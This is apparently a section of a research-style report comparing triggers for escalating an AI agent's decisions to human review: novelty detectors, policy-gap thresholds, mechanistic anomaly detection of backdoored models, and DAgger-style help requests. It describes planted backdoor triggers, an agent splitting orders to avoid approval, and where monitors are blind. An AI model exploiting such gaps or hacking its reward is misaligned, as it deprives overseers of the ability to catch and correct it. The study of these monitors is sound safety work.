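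### Measuring novelty

One way to measure novelty is to fit a density model, which estimates how probable each input is, and flag inputs with a low probability. Another is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The networks tend to agree on inputs where the data determine the answer and disagree on others, so their disagreement can indicate novelty.

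A third approach measures distance in a network's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. With m for the average features of the training data and Σ for their covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance of features x is

D(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)]

For a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) reports near-perfect detection of text from another domain using distances in a pretrained language model, without further training on the familiar text.

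A robot can also use its network's internal features to decide when to ask for help. *Learning When to Ask for Help* (Igbinedion and Karaman, 2023) trained a small second network on the position of the goal and the visual features of a finished navigation network. The second network was rewarded when the robot reached the goal and penalized for using help. In simulated homes, the robot's success rate rose from 52 to 91 percent, with a route planner taking the human's place for 30 percent of the actions. In a simulated university building that looked quite different, with a real person helping, it rose from 7 to 93 percent at an interaction rate of 23 percent, though this test seems to have had only 14 runs. The method is partly learning to defer, because it learns when help is worth the penalty, but it doesn't need to predict what a person would do.

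### When foreign data look likely

Density models can rate unfamiliar images as likelier than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on pictures of house numbers. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower figure means a likelier image. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the model rated the average house number as likelier by about 3,300 bits. Two other families of density model made the same error. A model trained on house numbers did not rate the photographs as likelier, so the error doesn't always occur when the datasets are swapped.

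A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, 100 heads in a row is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence of 100 flips with ten tails, even though we should expect about ten tails. Similarly, a nearly blank order form could be more probable than any real order on file, even though the company has never received such a form.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced part of the problem to background. For a model trained on pictures of clothing, the share of empty pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood. Their remedy is a second model, p₀, trained on copies of the data with some of the pixels changed at random. The changes destroy the objects but leave the general background statistics. The score is

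ln p(x) − ln p₀(x)

and a low value suggests novelty. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels, just as the gap cancels the improbability of any exact wording.

The table compares the methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

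| Method | Clothing v. handwritten digits | Known v. newly discovered bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Density model | 0.089 | 0.626 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.755 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.695 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.525 |

The bacteria results are probably the better guide to a company's problems. The new classes are related to the known ones and the DNA fragments are short, so even the best method often gets the order wrong. Ren and colleagues also found that new classes were easier to detect when they were genetically further from the known ones. Similarly, a closed port is easier to notice than one new clause in a familiar contract.

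A more accurate density model isn't necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a test in which a density model of image features got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images as it was made steadily less accurate. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five kinds of correction for this problem since 2018 and proposes another method, which judges batches of inputs instead of single ones.

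### The same ratio in language models

A likelihood ratio between two language models is very close to the gap. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compared a base model with a version fine-tuned on one kind of text:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high S suggests unfamiliar text. If we treat the fine-tuned model as the optimized policy and the base model as the imitation policy, ln S is the negative of the gap. The unfamiliarity alarm therefore fires when the gap is low, while the review trigger fires when it is high.

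The ratio often works extremely well on whole texts. With a model fine-tuned on newsgroup posts, it separated the posts from sentences in film reviews with an AUROC of 1.000. The fine-tuned model's probability alone scored 0.008, because language models give shorter texts higher probabilities. The ratio did worse than the probability alone on spam text messages (0.866 against 0.960), perhaps because deliberate misspellings are improbable under the base model too.

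But these were texts given to the model, so the results show that the ratio can recognise unfamiliar situations. Zhang and colleagues' tests on question answering come closer to decisions. Many questions are too short to judge, so the fine-tuned model answers first, and the ratio then splits into two factors:

S(question, answer) = S(question) × S(answer | question)

The gap for the answer is the negative logarithm of the last factor. In one example, a model fine-tuned on mathematics is asked whether the US has nuclear power plants. It divides 30 states by 50, takes 60 percent of 50, and answers 30.

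The next table shows how well the gap for the answer detects unfamiliar questions. A large gap counts as the warning sign, as it does for the trigger. This reverses Zhang and colleagues' scoring.

| Unfamiliar questions | AUROC, mathematics model | AUROC, law model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Physical common sense | 0.01 | 0.996 |

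For the mathematics model, unfamiliar questions usually led to smaller gaps than mathematics problems did, so a trigger based on the gap would have sent reviewers mostly ordinary mathematics and let the nuclear answers through. For the law model, the trigger would have worked as hoped. The gap clearly contains information about familiarity, but a company couldn't know in advance whether a large gap meant that a question was unfamiliar or familiar. A score that compares the two models' probabilities for the answer alone, without the question, did better than chance in all six pairs, but it leaves out the situation the agent was responding to.

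These tests also don't show whether the gap detects bad decisions. The labels recorded where each question came from, and an answer to an unfamiliar question can be correct and harmless.

### An imitation policy that is too sure of itself

The gap can also become huge in unfamiliar situations because of a fault in the imitation policy. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied policies for simulated robots, where an action is a set of continuous numbers. The usual imitation policy outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number. Away from the demonstrations, the standard deviation collapsed towards zero, even where the mean was a poor guess. It should have grown, because the policy had no data there.

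When both policies are normal distributions, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the gap is

gap(a) = ln(σ_h / σ_π) + (a − μ_h)² / (2σ_h²) − (a − μ_π)² / (2σ_π²)

As σ_h shrinks, the middle term grows without bound. Suppose the purchasing agent chooses how many boxes to order. The imitation policy's mean is 100, and the agent's distribution has a standard deviation of 5 and is centred on the quantity it orders.

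| Imitation policy's standard deviation | Gap, 100 boxes | Gap, 110 boxes | Gap, 150 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (familiar situation) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 (unfamiliar, collapsed) | −1.6 | 48.4 | 1,248.4 |
| 50 (unfamiliar, properly uncertain) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

With a 3-nat threshold, an order of 110 boxes passes in a familiar situation but triggers a review once the standard deviation collapses, even though the ten extra boxes may be harmless. The gap fails as a novelty alarm in the cases that most need one, although this side effect could make it look like one. If both policies extrapolate to 100 boxes, the gap is negative however strange the situation, so it triggers no review.

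Properly estimated uncertainty has its own cost. In the last row, the imitation policy is so unsure that even 150 boxes stay below the threshold, although the same order would have had a gap of 13.2 nats in a familiar situation. The system should therefore treat a wide standard deviation as a reason for review in itself. (The pessimistic imitator described earlier has this built in, since it asks for help when its candidate models disagree.)

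Rudner and colleagues studied training, where the inflated KL penalty pushes an agent towards bad imitation in situations the demonstrations never covered. In a door-opening task, they gave several imitation policies identical means and varied only how they estimated uncertainty. Agents trained against ensembles and other common neural-network methods succeeded at most 20 percent of the time, even with a minimum standard deviation. Agents trained against a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to recorded cases and grows less certain further away from them, succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time. The Gaussian process took more computing time, about four times as much per round in another task with 15,000 data points.

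They didn't test policies that choose from a short list, but something similar could happen there, because classifiers can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. If the imitation policy gives one option a probability of 99.9 percent, every other option has a surprise of at least 6.9 nats, whether or not that confidence is justified.

### Was it done for the usual reason?

An agent can also take an ordinary action in an ordinary situation for an abnormal reason. Suppose someone tampered with the purchasing agent's training so that it renews any contract whose paperwork contains a certain phrase. The gap for renewing is always small, and the phrase may look like standard legal text.

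Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed in 2022, tries to catch such cases by checking whether a model produced its output in the usual way. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model predicts the same picture whether the diamond stays put or a thief swaps it for a fake, but it should arrive at that picture differently in each case. ARC distinguishes this from novelty detection because a model may process a strange input normally or an innocuous one abnormally.

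Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models that answered correctly when a prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and used a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. They trained the detectors on easy Alice questions, then had them pick out the Bob cases among harder questions with new names.

The faulty rule often gives the right answer, and in those cases the gap can't detect it, because the gap only compares outputs. The detectors did about as well in those cases as elsewhere. On the language model Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the two rules agree and 0.79 where they differ.

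The detectors were unreliable. On Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic but only 0.42 to 0.53 on other subjects. The model had not learned the Bob habit properly on some of those subjects, but detection was also poor on questions about city populations and the sentiment of texts, where it had learned the habit. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, a post from the group behind the study, calls the Llama results discouraging and says the group is giving this work a lower priority for now.

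The latest results are much better, at least for backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make about a thousand small changes to the model's weights and record how its loss changes on each of a set of trusted examples and on the output under test. If the output relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together, so a low average correlation is a warning sign.

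In one test, the model answered every request with an insult if the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. Keenan and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance. On a model trained to make its internal features look normal, the scores were 1.00 and 0.66, respectively. These backdoors are easy to detect in one respect, because a base model would hardly ever answer a polite request with that insult. The gap should therefore catch them too.

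The method also perfectly separated Alice from Bob on arithmetic questions where both answer only "True" or "False". But arithmetic was the easy subject for Johnston and colleagues, whose best detectors also reached 1.00 on it. Keenan and colleagues also tested only those two names, while Johnston and colleagues had added more because a detector could succeed by detecting the name. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the method would perform on the subjects where earlier detectors failed.

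Speed is another obstacle. The method took about 26 seconds per output on an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over a large batch. A company could wait that long for a purchase but not for every message. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a detector that needs little compute on everything and theirs only on the cases it flags. The method also needs examples in which both the model's outputs and its reasons are known to be sound.

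### Which failures each alarm can see

| Case | Gap | Novelty alarm | Mechanistic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent splits a routine order | Usually | No | Only if its internal processing is unusual |
| Both policies renew with a sanctioned supplier | No | Yes, if the notice changes the input enough | Possibly |
| A planted phrase makes the agent renew | No | Only if the phrase looks unusual | Yes, if the method works on this task |
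| Buyers and agent both accept a hidden overcharge | No | No | No |
| The agent places a harmless first order for a new warehouse | False alarm if the imitation policy is overconfident | False alarm | Possible false alarm |

The mechanistic check can miss the split order because an agent may find it through the same search for a high score that produces its good decisions. If those good decisions make up the trusted set, the processing behind the split order looks normal.

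Using all three alarms would catch more failures but also interrupt more good decisions. If each wrongly flags 2 percent of acceptable orders, independently of the others, a reviewer sees 5.9 percent of those orders. The reviewer also needs to know which alarm fired. After a large gap, the reviewer needs to examine the proposed action. That action may look ordinary after a novelty alarm, as with the sanctioned supplier, and the reviewer has to work out what the new situation requires before looking at the agent's proposal.

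## How well has disagreement worked as a trigger in experiments?

Most tests of disagreement as a trigger come from image recognition, driving and robotics. A computer program usually takes the place of the human, and most of the systems compare labels, steering angles or joint movements instead of probabilities.

### Two networks and a perfect reviewer

The simplest test is Fridman and colleagues' experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They treated one image classifier, ResNet-50, as the system in charge and a second, VGG-16, as its critic. They counted a photograph as escalated whenever the two networks' top answers differed, which happened 23.3 percent of the time. They used no human reviewers and instead assumed that a reviewer would label every escalated photograph correctly.

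| Method | Top answer wrong | Correct label not among top five |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| Both networks combined, no reviewer | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| Reviewer sees a random 23.3% | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Reviewer sees the disagreements | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Disagreement caught far more errors than random checks of the same number of photographs. It caught 57.6 percent of ResNet-50's wrong top answers, and ResNet-50 had got 62.4 percent of the escalated photographs wrong. It missed the errors where both networks gave the same wrong label, which happened in about one in seven of the cases where they agreed. Disagreement is therefore more useful as a trigger when the two systems' errors are more independent.

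The share of false alarms depends on what counts as an error. When an answer was acceptable as long as the correct label was among the network's top five, only 22.2 percent of the escalated photographs were errors, because the networks often had different first choices when both had the correct label in their top five. A purchasing decision is more like this, since renewing and negotiating may both be acceptable, and a reviewer learns little from a disagreement between two acceptable options.

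### Steering and rare events

Fridman and colleagues also tested the idea on the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot. A second network predicted a steering angle from video, and the system added up the difference between that angle and Autopilot's over one second. If the total passed a threshold, the system raised an alarm. The alarm was meant to predict disengagements, when the driver takes back control or Autopilot gives it up.

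The second network learned from 420 hours of driving in which Autopilot was steering, so it modelled Autopilot's driving rather than a human's. An alarm meant that Autopilot was steering differently from what its past behaviour would suggest. Human drivers' decisions entered the experiment only through the disengagements, and Autopilot initiated some of those.

At the best threshold, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 9.6 percent, which the paper reports as 90.4 percent accuracy. (Its abstract presents the same number as the share of challenging disengagements that the system predicted, which is a different quantity.) But the test drew its one-second windows evenly from periods around disengagements and from other driving. On a real road, most seconds are uneventful. If r is the share of windows that precede a disengagement, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate,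 then

share of alarms that are correct = r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f]

The table assumes that m and f are both 9.6 percent.

| Windows that precede a disengagement | Alarms per 1,000 windows | Correct alarms per 1,000 windows | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 452 | 90.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 177 | 90 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 104 | 9 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97 | 0.9 | 0.9% |

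The detector is as good in the last row as in the first, but it raises 106 false alarms for every correct one. For half of the alarms in that row to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9.6 percent to about 0.09 percent.

The real figure for these drives was probably in the middle. The study counted 6,500 disengagements. If they all occurred in the same 420 hours, the six-second periods around them made up about 2.6 percent of the driving, and about a fifth of the alarms would have been correct.

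A trigger can be worth using even if 99 in 100 of its alarms are false. In the purchasing example, a review is worth its cost if the chance of an error is above 0.5 percent, so an alarm that is correct 0.9 percent of the time is worth reviewing. But the 0.5 percent threshold holds only if the reviewer catches every error, and someone who has just approved a hundred good orders in a row may not read the next one very carefully.

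### When should a learner hand over control?

Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem for about a decade. A robot that learns from recorded demonstrations soon makes a small mistake, which leads it into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger ones. A method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses this by letting the learner act during training. An expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on those answers. Answering for every situation is tiring for a human expert, so later versions include a rule for when the expert should step in.

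Disagreement is a more reliable sign of error in these experiments than it would be for the proposed trigger, because the learner is meant to copy the expert and any departure counts as an error. An optimized policy may depart from what people do because it has found something better.

Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger was an early system that used disagreement as a trigger. Its expert was a rule-based controller in a racing simulator, with direct access to the positions and speeds of the other cars. A small extra network learned to predict whether the learner's steering would differ from the controller's by more than about 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. At test time, this network selected whether the learner or the controller drove, without first checking what the controller would do.

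With this arrangement, a learner with only ordinary training on demonstrations drove its test laps perfectly. The controller drove 7.11 percent of the time on an empty track and 10.81 percent in traffic. Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicted disagreement one second ahead and saw a similar pattern. The advance warning matters for a human driver, who can't take the wheel instantly.

### Agreement by chance

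*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) compared disagreement with doubt. Its discrepancy rule lets the learner act if the learner's action is close enough to the expert's. Its doubt rule lets the learner act if the networks in an ensemble give similar enough answers, so doubt measures how unfamiliar a situation is. The discrepancy rule used the expert's actual action, so errors in a model of the expert can't explain the rule's performance.

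The first task was to balance an inverted pendulum, with a mathematical control law as the expert. Each situation consists of an angle and a speed, so the researchers could map every situation in which each rule let the learner act. They tuned the two rules to permit the same share of the map. The doubt rule let the learner act in situations close to those the expert had already labelled. The discrepancy rule let it act in patches all over the map, including dangerous regions where its answer matched the expert's only by chance.

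An action close to the expert's usually does little harm. But the pendulum has a limit beyond which even the expert can't recover it, and near that limit a small error is enough to push it past. A fixed threshold is therefore too strict where mistakes do little harm and too lax near the limit.

In another version, Menda and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance and repeated the training 30 times. The pendulum never passed the point of no return under the doubt rule, while under the discrepancy rule it sometimes did at both thresholds tried. The stricter threshold led to fewer failures, but the learner also learned less.

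The second task was to control a simulated running robot, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning as the expert. The doubt rule again produced better learners than the other rule for the same loss in the joint performance of learner and expert. Using both rules together gave the best joint performance, as expected, because the combined test is stricter.

This is evidence against relying on disagreement alone, but it doesn't show that doubt is enough. The doubt rule lets the learner do anything in a familiar situation. Menda and colleagues assume that familiar situations are safe because experts keep away from danger. They note that this assumption fails where the expert regularly has to pass close to an unsafe state.

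### Adding the risk of failure

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ThriftyDAgger* that a task familiar to a robot, such as moving an eating utensil close to someone's mouth, may still demand precision. They also argue that disagreement is a poor measure of risk, because a large difference from the expert is harmless while a gripper moves through empty space, but a small one can ruin a grasp.

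Their robot calls a person if its situation is novel or if the task is likely to fail. A network estimates the second part:

risk = 1 − estimated probability of reaching the goal (discounted for delay)

The user sets a budget, such as calls on 1 percent of steps, and the program sets both thresholds at the matching percentile of past readings. A company could set the gap threshold the same way instead of choosing a number of nats by hand.

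In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. A real person took control through a keyboard when needed. The table shows how the trained robots did, first alone and then with a person on call.

| Rule for calling the person | Success alone | Success with help | Calls per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted disagreement (SafeDAgger) | 24% | 85% | 4.00 |
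| The same, with longer interventions (LazyDAgger) | 48% | 55% | 1.73 |
| Novelty only | 49% | 90% | 1.39 |
| Risk only | 49% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Novelty or risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 73% | 100% | 1.35 |
| The person watches throughout and decides | 57% | 100% | 1.15 |

Calling for help when disagreement was predicted rescued many runs, but it took about three times as many calls as ThriftyDAgger. The comparison is imperfect because each rule also affected how its own robot was trained, and there were only 20 runs with help per rule. A rule based on risk alone called for help too rarely to be of much use.

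In a follow-up, ten participants each looked after three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With SafeDAgger, they answered 22.1 calls on average, the robots completed 3.0 tasks and the participants found 17.7 pairs of cards. With ThriftyDAgger, the figures were 7.9 calls, 9.2 tasks and 33.0 pairs. When the participants instead watched all three robots without the card game and stepped in when they saw fit, the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. This suggests that a good trigger can work better than constant human attention when one person watches several machines.

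Kobayashi (2026) points out in *CubeDAgger* that people react late when control passes to them, and that a sudden switch can make a moving robot unstable. The paper's method replaces the switch with a compromise between the actions that the expert and an ensemble of learners propose. A real four-legged robot learned to scoop up balls in 30 minutes of interaction with a human expert. The method wouldn't help the purchasing agent, since there is no compromise between renewing a contract and splitting an order, but a purchase can usually wait for the reviewer.

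### An imperfect teacher

The method most similar to a surprise threshold is EGPO, from *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021). While an agent learns to drive, a guardian checks how probable the agent's action is under an expert policy and takes over if the probability is too low. The expert is itself a trained policy. The paper proves a limit on the guarded agent's expected failures, but that limit rises the more often the expert fails.

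In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) compare two rules for when a mediocre teacher should take over from a student. Below, h is the teacher's policy and π is the student's.

Action-based: take over if −Σ h(a) ln π(a) > k

Value-based: take over if V_h − Σ π(a) Q_h(a) > ε

The left side of the action-based rule is large when the student would rarely do what the teacher does. It equals KL(h‖π) plus a term that measures how varied the teacher's behaviour is. The rule therefore measures divergence in the opposite direction from the gap, and it is most sensitive to cases where the student almost never does something the teacher does often.

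In the value-based rule, V_h is the expected reward if the teacher drives from now on. Q_h(a) is the expected reward if the student takes action a and the teacher drives afterwards. The teacher takes over only if the student's action would lower the expected reward by more than ε.

Suppose a slow car is ahead, and the student would overtake it but the cautious teacher would stay behind. Under the action-based rule, the teacher takes over every time, so the student never overtakes, but under the value-based rule the student can overtake if the expected reward is high enough.

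The bounds show the same difference. Let J be the expected discounted reward and "mix" the student and teacher driving together. Let D be the largest KL(h‖π) that the action-based rule tolerates, R the largest reward for one step and γ the discount factor. In slightly simplified form,

action-based: |J(mix) − J(h)| ≤ √(2D) × R / (1 − γ)²

value-based: J(mix) ≥ J(h) − ε / (1 − γ)

The first bound limits how much worse or better than the teacher the pair can do, while the second limits only how much worse. The second comes from adding up the losses over the steps the student keeps. Each loss is at most ε by the teacher's estimate, and later steps count for less. With γ at 0.99, the second bound multiplies ε by 100, while the first has a factor of 10,000.

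The experiments used a driving simulator and teachers of high, medium and low ability, taken from different stages of one training run. Students under the value-based rule learned to drive well whichever teacher they had. Students under EGPO did much worse with the medium and low teachers, and their teachers kept taking over throughout training. EGPO did best on a pendulum task with only one number to control, but did poorly on two simulated walking robots.

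EGPO also did very badly with one teacher whose behaviour varied little. That teacher gave a low probability to almost every action the student took, so it took over constantly. An overconfident imitation policy would likewise make the gap trigger human review constantly.

### Values depend on the reward

The value-based rule has a serious drawback as a safety check because its values come from the reward. Xue and colleagues say the method may not work where no reward is available. A wrong reward is worse, because the rule then allows actions that exploit the mistake.

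In the purchasing example, the imitation policy earns an average proxy reward of 1.51, and splitting an order earns 8. If we apply the rule to single actions with the imitation policy as the teacher, splitting scores 6.49 above the teacher's average, so it doesn't trigger review. With ε at 0.4, only renewing the contract triggers review, because its reward of 1 is 0.51 below that average.

In a KL-regularized agent, a large gap marks an action that scores unusually well on the proxy, whereas the value-based rule triggers review when an action scores unusually badly. The rule can catch incompetence, but it misses reward hacking because reward hacking scores well.

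ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate has a milder form of the same problem, because it depends on a test for whether the robot has reached its goal. That test is easy to get right when the task is putting a ring on a peg, but harder for a purchasing agent. If the agent split one purchase into five orders, a test that checked only whether each order went through would count five successes.

### Predicting when the expert would object

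Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, improve on earlier uses of disagreement by training a network to score how likely an expert is to step in. The network learns to give −1 to the expert's actions and +1 to the learner's actions that differ too much from the expert's. Training also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so the learner can ask for help before it makes a mistake. The learner asks when the score is in the top 5 percent of its recent range.

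The table shows how often each learner reached its destination in a driving simulator, driving alone after 2,000 steps of expert help.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations only | 33% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% |
| New method without looking ahead | 57% |
| New method | 82% |
| The expert itself | 84% |

This seems to contradict the result from Menda and colleagues, whose doubt rule beat disagreement. Here, doubt fails in situations the learner has seen often but still handles badly. In one example, the car in front suddenly turns right and the expert would step in, but the ensemble's doubt stays below its threshold. However, the version that didn't look ahead did no better than the doubt-based methods, so disagreement at the current step wasn't enough by itself. The purchasing agent that missed its contract deadline would also need a trigger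 that looks ahead.

Cai and colleagues used a neural network as the expert in this test, explaining that experiments with real people take a long time and give very variable results. They also assume that the expert always behaves correctly, which removes the difficulty that Xue and colleagues had raised. The learner had no help during the final test, so the success rates show which rule collects the most useful lessons. They don't measure how well a rule stops bad decisions after training has ended, which is the purpose of a trigger.

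### Asking too late

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) looks for a single best rule for when to ask an expert for help. It uses a benchmark called YRC-Bench to compare 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and tasks for a robot arm. In each environment, a learner trained on one set of tasks faces a different set and can ask an expert for help at a penalty. The experts are trained policies or hand-written programs. Most of the methods decide when to ask based on the learner's own uncertainty or signs that its input is unusual. None can see what the expert would do, so the benchmark tests alternatives to the disagreement trigger more than the trigger itself.

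Even the most successful methods came first in only 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a frequency tuned in practice runs, beat more sophisticated rules in several environments. In 10 environments, a rule trained on the test tasks themselves, with the expert present, scored substantially higher, so there was plenty of room to do better.

An earlier experiment on a single video game helps explain why the learner's own uncertainty is a weak signal. In CoinRun, a character has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was somewhere else, they often ran past it to the end of the level, apparently because they had learned "move right" instead of "move to the coin". This is goal misgeneralization, where an agent learns a goal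 that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask for help from a second agent that had trained on levels with the coin in random places. They tried five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next action as triggers for asking, each on 1,000 levels. The agent did better with each measure than with no help, but it mostly asked when it reached the wall at the far right and found no coin there, and rarely as it passed the coin. Asking at random worked clearly better than all five measures, probably because some of the random requests came early enough to help.

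A novelty alarm that used the agent's internal features did about as well as random asking. Purely to diagnose the problem, the researchers trained two more rules directly on the test levels. The rule given the screen image asked for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the agent tended to jump over the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. In YRC-Bench, rules trained on the test tasks also did better in 15 of the 19 environments when they had the raw input.

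This is a reason to compare an agent with a separate model of human behaviour instead of relying on its own doubts. Nobody has computed the gap in CoinRun, but we can roughly predict it. An imitation policy fitted to people playing the original levels would probably miss the problem too, because those records fit "move right" just as well as "move to the coin". If the records included levels with the coin in other places, the imitation policy would predict that a player would stop for it. The gap would then be large when the agent jumped over the coin, triggering the call for help before the mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents pursued the coin more reliably when it was randomly placed in more of their training levels. Varied human records should help an imitation policy in a similar way.

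## What happens when both policies have the same blind spot?

The agent and the imitation policy share a blind spot when both give substantial probability to the same kind of harmful decision, such as running past the coin in CoinRun. How much probability counts as substantial depends on the threshold. Because the gap can't exceed surprise, a 3-nat trigger never escalates an action that people take in at least 5 percent of cases, however often the agent takes it.

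### When a bad habit is common

Suppose the company's buyers split a fifth of their orders to avoid approval. The imitation policy now gives renewing a probability of 0.48, negotiating 0.24, switching supplier 0.08 and splitting 0.20. The proxy rewards are unchanged, and the agent again trains with β = 1. It splits 99 percent of orders, with a gap of 1.60 nats, which does not trigger human review.

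The table shows how this depends on the buyers' habits. In every row, the other three options keep roughly the same proportions to each other.

| Orders the buyers split | Orders the agent splits | Gap for a split order | Escalated at 3 nats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 34% | 5.82 | Yes |
| 1% | 84% | 4.43 | Yes |
| 5% | 96% | 2.96 | No |
| 20% | 99% | 1.60 | No |

The more often people split orders, the more often the agent does too, and the smaller the gap between the two policies becomes. If each split costs 1,000, the buyers in the last row lose an average of 200 per order and the agent loses 992. A trigger based on surprise does no better, because the surprise of a split order is only 1.61 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would split every order, because the best-scoring tenth of the buyers' actions consists entirely of splits.

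A threshold of 1.5 nats would catch these orders, but it would also escalate anything else the agent does at least 4.5 times as often as people do. A running total would be more selective, because two split orders in a row add up to 3.2 nats. The total grows only because the agent splits orders so much more often than the buyers do. With the hidden overcharge, both policies renew the contract about equally often, so every gap is close to zero and the total never grows.

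### How the two policies come to share an error

Order splitting is a harmful habit of the human buyers in the data, and the imitation policy predicts it correctly. More records of the same buyers would only make the prediction more precise.

The agent can also inherit an error from the imitation policy it started from. Suppose that policy confuses two suppliers with similar names and sends 30 percent of renewals to the wrong one, a mistake no human buyer makes. If the proxy reward counts only price and speed, correct and misdirected renewals score the same. As shown earlier, KL-regularized training then leaves their proportions unchanged, so the agent also misdirects 30 percent of its renewals, and these have the same gap as the correct ones.

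Training the two policies separately removes that direct link, but they may still have learned from the same text. If most web pages about a tax rule describe last year's version, two language models trained on those pages will probably both apply the old version.

Some errors come from missing information. The overcharge might show up only on delivery notes that neither model receives, so more training on the existing inputs won't help. Even agents that gather their own information may look in the same places. *Taxi* (2026) compared how AI agents investigated possible security flaws in software. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical behaviour, two different models working on the same flaw scored 0.58, while one model working on two different flaws scored 0.29.

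Both policies can also have the right information but extrapolate from it in the same wrong way, as with the supplier on the sanctions list.

### Programs written apart

Engineers have tried for decades to make errors independent. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and votes on the output. When there are only two versions and they disagree, neither has a majority, so the system can only react to the disagreement. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 used two programs in this way and disconnected when their outputs differed by more than a set amount.

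*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the project with each other, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared 241 output values per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

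Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. Yet two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but some students made the same mistake of checking for only one of these angles. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

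Programs written separately can still fail together, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail in 1 percent of cases, but all the failures fall in the hardest 2 percent, where each program fails half the time. Both then fail in 0.5 percent of cases, which is 50 times the 0.01 percent expected if their failures were independent. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes this theory and a refinement of it, in which programs can fail together less often than if their failures were independent, provided that different methods make different cases hard.

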